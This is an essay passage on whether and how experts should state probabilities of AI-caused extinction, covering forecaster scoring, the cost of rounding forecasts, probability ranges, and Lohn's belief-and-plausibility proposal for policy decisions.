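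Deducing a probability requires a theory that people trust. Asteroid researchers can use physics and the record of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. Some researchers use the computing power of the brain to estimate how much human-level AI would need, but this doesn't address the risk of losing control of it.

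That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which people might trust if she had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could help, because nobody has one on extinction and a record on other events wouldn't reliably show whether she overstates small risks. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. G would then overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

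Those totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions in this example, which adds luck, and because only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to distinguish them. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either rule. People could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks, but they still couldn't know whether someone who exaggerates the risk of dam failures also exaggerates the risk of extinction.

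Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because AI attracts people who believe it can transform the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low because they think people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule may be fair in politics, but it is a poor way to estimate a risk. They also prefer superforecasters' estimates to AI experts', but the 2022 tournament's later scores don't support that preference.

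Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in principle, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can inform policy. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public speakers' arguments about AI risk, records a stronger objection from two speakers, who hold that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. This standard is too strict, because it would rule out estimating the chance of any event that has never happened. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the usual reply, that every event is unique in some way and has precedents if its class is defined broadly enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a matter of degree, but they think AI extinction has much weaker precedents than the wars and currency crises that forecasters usually handle.

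A week after Hubinger's post, the journalist Amanda Shendruk brought the objection to general readers. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, whereas an expert's p(doom) rests on the expert's reputation, and that averaging these numbers only produces another baseless one. Shendruk also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, of which the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 examples.

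Shendruk is right that experts' reputations give their estimates much of their influence, but two of the article's claims are too strong. Shendruk claims that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. In the 2022 tournament, experts were far more accurate than educated members of the public on the questions that have resolved, though this doesn't show that experts are better on extinction. Shendruk also claims that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, but in the Zurich experiments people's concern about those harms stayed high after they read dramatic warnings. The article also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which makes the deadline about six years earlier.

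### Choosing a policy without a number

Defenders of probabilities reply that nobody can choose a policy without some view of the risk. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) argue that to support a foreign policy decision, a person has to believe it is likely enough to succeed to justify its costs. Suppose that restricting AI development would cut the risk of extinction by a fifth and would cost 0.2% as much as extinction. A government that wants to minimize expected loss should restrict AI if the risk is above 1%, but not if it is below. The government doesn't need an exact estimate, but it has to judge whether the risk is more likely to be above or below 1%.

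Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions and to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. If so, a government could reject them without estimating anything. But the claim that restrictions would increase the risk is a forecast about an unprecedented situation. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of that forecast when they think the evidence is so poor. Englander also asked why a policy should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

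Their better defence is that a restriction is legitimate only if the government can justify it to those it affects. A minister may privately believe that the risk is above 1% and still be unable to show this to a company that the restriction would ruin. This argument is strong against costly, coercive policies and much weaker against cheap ones, such as funding research.

Some people try to argue for precaution without an exact figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify it. But that argument still contains a number, and someone who puts the chance at one in a million can reject it. Lowering the threshold far enough to include that person would raise Narayanan and Kapoor's other worry, that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even the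 tiniest probability makes preventing it everyone's top priority.

Experts who leave out a number can still have one in mind. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". According to Friedman and colleagues, Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and approved the invasion.

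Numbers can be misread too, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather "cut the charade of quantification". They cite Lina Khan, who called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which puts their limit near 0.015%. Without these numbers, readers couldn't see how much the two meanings of "optimist" differ.

Another reader of the essay objected that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single p(doom) doesn't show. For asteroids, researchers can estimate the risk if nobody acts. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. An expert could at least give two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't.

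*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) also defends giving probabilities for unprecedented events. Hickman works at Metaculus, so has a professional interest in forecasting. A summary of the post lists accountability as one benefit, because published probabilities show over time who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI progress, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of extinction, because nobody will be able to score them.

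### What rounding costs

The best evidence that precise numbers carry information comes from Friedman and colleagues. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics whose answers were later known. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and measured how much worse the Brier score became. For example, with three equal categories, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83.3%.

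| Categories | All forecasters: average loss (median) | Superforecasters: average loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with phrases like "we judge" | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562% (142%) |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236% (55%) |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Seven in the 2015 US intelligence directive | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Using the official seven-step scale barely reduced accuracy for most people. Superforecasters lost much more, although their percentage losses look large partly because their scores were already so good. An hour's training in probability helped people use finer distinctions, whereas education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

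This result probably does not apply to AI extinction. People made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and none looked several years ahead. Most estimates of AI extinction also fall in the lowest of the seven equal categories, 0 to 14%, where the result is weaker. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in that category, accuracy across all forecasters fell by 3.4% on average but rose by 0.5% at the median. Under the logarithmic score, rounding improved both mean and median accuracy. Only the superforecasters clearly lost information by rounding in that category.

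Even superforecasters may not be able to distinguish reliably between probabilities this small. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The 0.38% and 3% estimates from the 2022 tournament would both fall in the lowest category. For the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues also had to change every forecast of zero to 1%, so that test can't reward anyone for distinguishing a 1% risk from a much smaller one.

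Friedman told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM) that precision improved accuracy most on very rare events, but "very rare" in this data presumably means a few percent. The study therefore supports saying "20%" or "1%" instead of calling both "unlikely", but it can't justify the second digit of 0.38%.

### A range instead of a number

An expert who can't defend a single number can give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Someone who says "between 0.1% and 20%" treats extinction like drawing a red ball from an urn of 1,000 balls, knowing only that between 1 and 200 of them are red. She doesn't claim that 10% is more likely to be right than 1%.

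A minister can sometimes act on that range alone. Suppose a safeguard would remove the risk completely. If it costs 0.05% as much as the catastrophe, it is worth buying at every probability in the range, and if it costs 30% as much, it is never worth buying. If it costs 5% as much, the minister can't decide from the range alone, because the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is 20% but not if it is 0.1%.

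Ministers can also use the range to rank policies that have the same aim. If two safeguards cost the same and one halves the risk while the other cuts it by a third, the one that halves it is better whatever the risk is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise suggests asking which measures remain effective across all plausible conditions. But the range would not help a minister choose between spending on AI and spending on a pandemic risk of 1%, because it includes 1%.

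To decide the hard cases, the minister needs an extra rule, and following it amounts to choosing the single number that the experts avoided giving. A minister who plans for the worst acts as though the risk were 20%. Another might want to minimise the largest possible regret. Buying the 5% safeguard would waste at most 4.9% of the cost of the catastrophe, if the risk is really 0.1%. Refusing it could lose up to 15% of that cost, if the risk is really 20%. This minister therefore buys, and would buy at any price up to about 10%, as if the experts had said 10%.

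New evidence may not narrow the range. For example, a finding that raises everyone's odds tenfold turns "0.1% to 20%" into about 1% to 71%. The range shrinks only if the evidence also shows that the people at one end were reasoning badly. Someone who really starts with "0 to 100%" can never learn anything from such findings.

Readers also misuse ranges. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that policymakers and journalists often turn a range into a single prediction by taking the middle or one of the ends. Others see a wide range, conclude that nobody knows anything, and ignore the risk. One of their examples is an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They argue that such a high upper limit is a reason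 to pay more attention to the risk.

This is right if someone has a good reason for the upper limit. But a careless forecaster can produce a high limit just by being vague. History casts doubt on the 7%, since a constant risk of that size would leave less than a 3% chance of getting through 50 years without such a war. AI has no comparable history, so readers have to ask who believes the top of the range and why. They also need to know whether a range like "between 0.1% and 20%" describes one person who is very unsure or two confident camps that disagree, as in the adversarial collaboration.

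### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to report their ignorance separately. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates the idea by asking what you can say about rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

You have seen three of the six faces, one with a star and two blank. One face in six is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the *belief* in a star. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is your ignorance. If someone insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

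For a catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

Two people can therefore have the same belief and give very different probabilities. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn shows that both could come from the same belief:

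| | *C* (belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 67% | 33% |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, both groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen. The sceptics think they have strong evidence that it won't, while the concerned group thinks almost nothing is known. More debate about the case for catastrophe would waste time, because the groups disagree about the case against it.

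Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility and doubts that it describes the real groups. The concerned group pointed to what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, which suggests that it did see more evidence for catastrophe. The example also depends on its formula for probability, which assumes that the unseen faces of the die resemble the seen ones. If you instead gave each unseen face an even chance of having a star, the probability of rolling a star would be 42%. Treating the two groups' ignorance in the same way would give 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned, reducing the gap from 250-fold to twofold. We would have to ask the experts to find out which formula fits their thinking.

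**Combining two experts.** Lohn then takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Suppose neither admits any ignorance, so that their views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying their numbers gives the amount of agreement and conflict:

- Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

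Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief is 0.03/(1 − 0.29), or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 0.03 and raises plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
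| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule turns 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it treats the experts as independent witnesses and in effect starts from 50%. Both estimates therefore count as evidence against a catastrophe. An analyst who started from 10% would count them as evidence for one and end up at 28%. AI experts are also far from independent, since they mostly weigh the same arguments. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a version of the logarithmic pool instead, which gives a belief of 0.052 if each expert is 30% reliable.

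Lohn acknowledges that different combination rules give different answers, that no rule is always best, and that some combinations give paradoxical results. One witness might be 99% sure that the murderer is Mustard and 1% sure that it is Green, while another is 99% sure that it is Plum and 1% sure that it is Green. Dempster's rule would then make Green's guilt certain, because Green is the only suspect both witnesses mention. Lohn also concedes that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may do it less accurately than with probabilities, which they have more practice using.

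The computer scientist Judea Pearl often criticizes belief functions, the mathematics behind Lohn's proposal. Lohn cites Pearl's warning that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability. The example above illustrates this, since Dempster's rule puts both at 4.2% even though neither expert's figure is below 15%. But Pearl also grants that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", and Lohn defends them mainly as a language.

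One danger of this language is that a claim nobody has investigated has a plausibility close to 100%, because there is no evidence against it. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate stronger policies. A minister who acted on plausibility alone would have to respond to every disaster that nobody has ruled out.

### Stating confidence alongside the number

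Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are useful even if nobody applies Dempster's rule to the answers.

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gave similar advice after reviewing 67 published claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard. Every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. The paper rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and found that none was clearly best. Individual opinion was easy to obtain but very poor at handling uncertainty. Adapting a large scientific model, as climate researchers can, scored high on everything except ease of use, but AI has no such model to adapt.

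The ratings are informal, and they changed within two years. In 2018 Rowe and Beard rated Cooke's classical model high for rigour and handling uncertainty. In 2020, with Fox, they rated weighted averages of experts' judgements, including Cooke's model, low to medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. In both papers they say that the classical model suits existential risks badly because it is so hard to test how well experts predict them.

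More data doesn't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended structured methods in which experts explain and revise their estimates. Experts in the 2022 tournament have since done this on a large scale and remained divided.

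Beard and colleagues' other advice is easier to follow. They say experts should set out their reasoning so that others can criticise it, and should state their confidence separately from the probability, as the IPCC does. In their view, experts often leave these out to protect their reputations, because a doubtful expert sounds less credible and a clear argument is easier to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

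Rowe and Beard expect that such labels would show high confidence in estimates of asteroid risk and low confidence in estimates of AI risk. Their advice is looser than the IPCC rules it cites as a model, under which experts usually give no probability when confidence is low. For AI, the looser approach seems better. A minister who reads "About 3% by 2100, with low confidence, because I am relying on theoretical arguments and have no past cases" can compare the estimate with others and has a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

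Rowe and Beard also hope that confidence labels would encourage experts to seek more agreement. That could backfire, because AI experts can agree just by adopting one another's numbers, which would raise the label without any new evidence. An expert should raise the label only for a new and independent reason.

Sometimes a better number isn't worth the effort. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to the review, treats knowing when a decision needs a risk analysis as part of doing risk analysis well. If a safeguard is worth its price even at a 0.1% risk, a minister can buy it without waiting for experts to settle whether the risk is really 20%.
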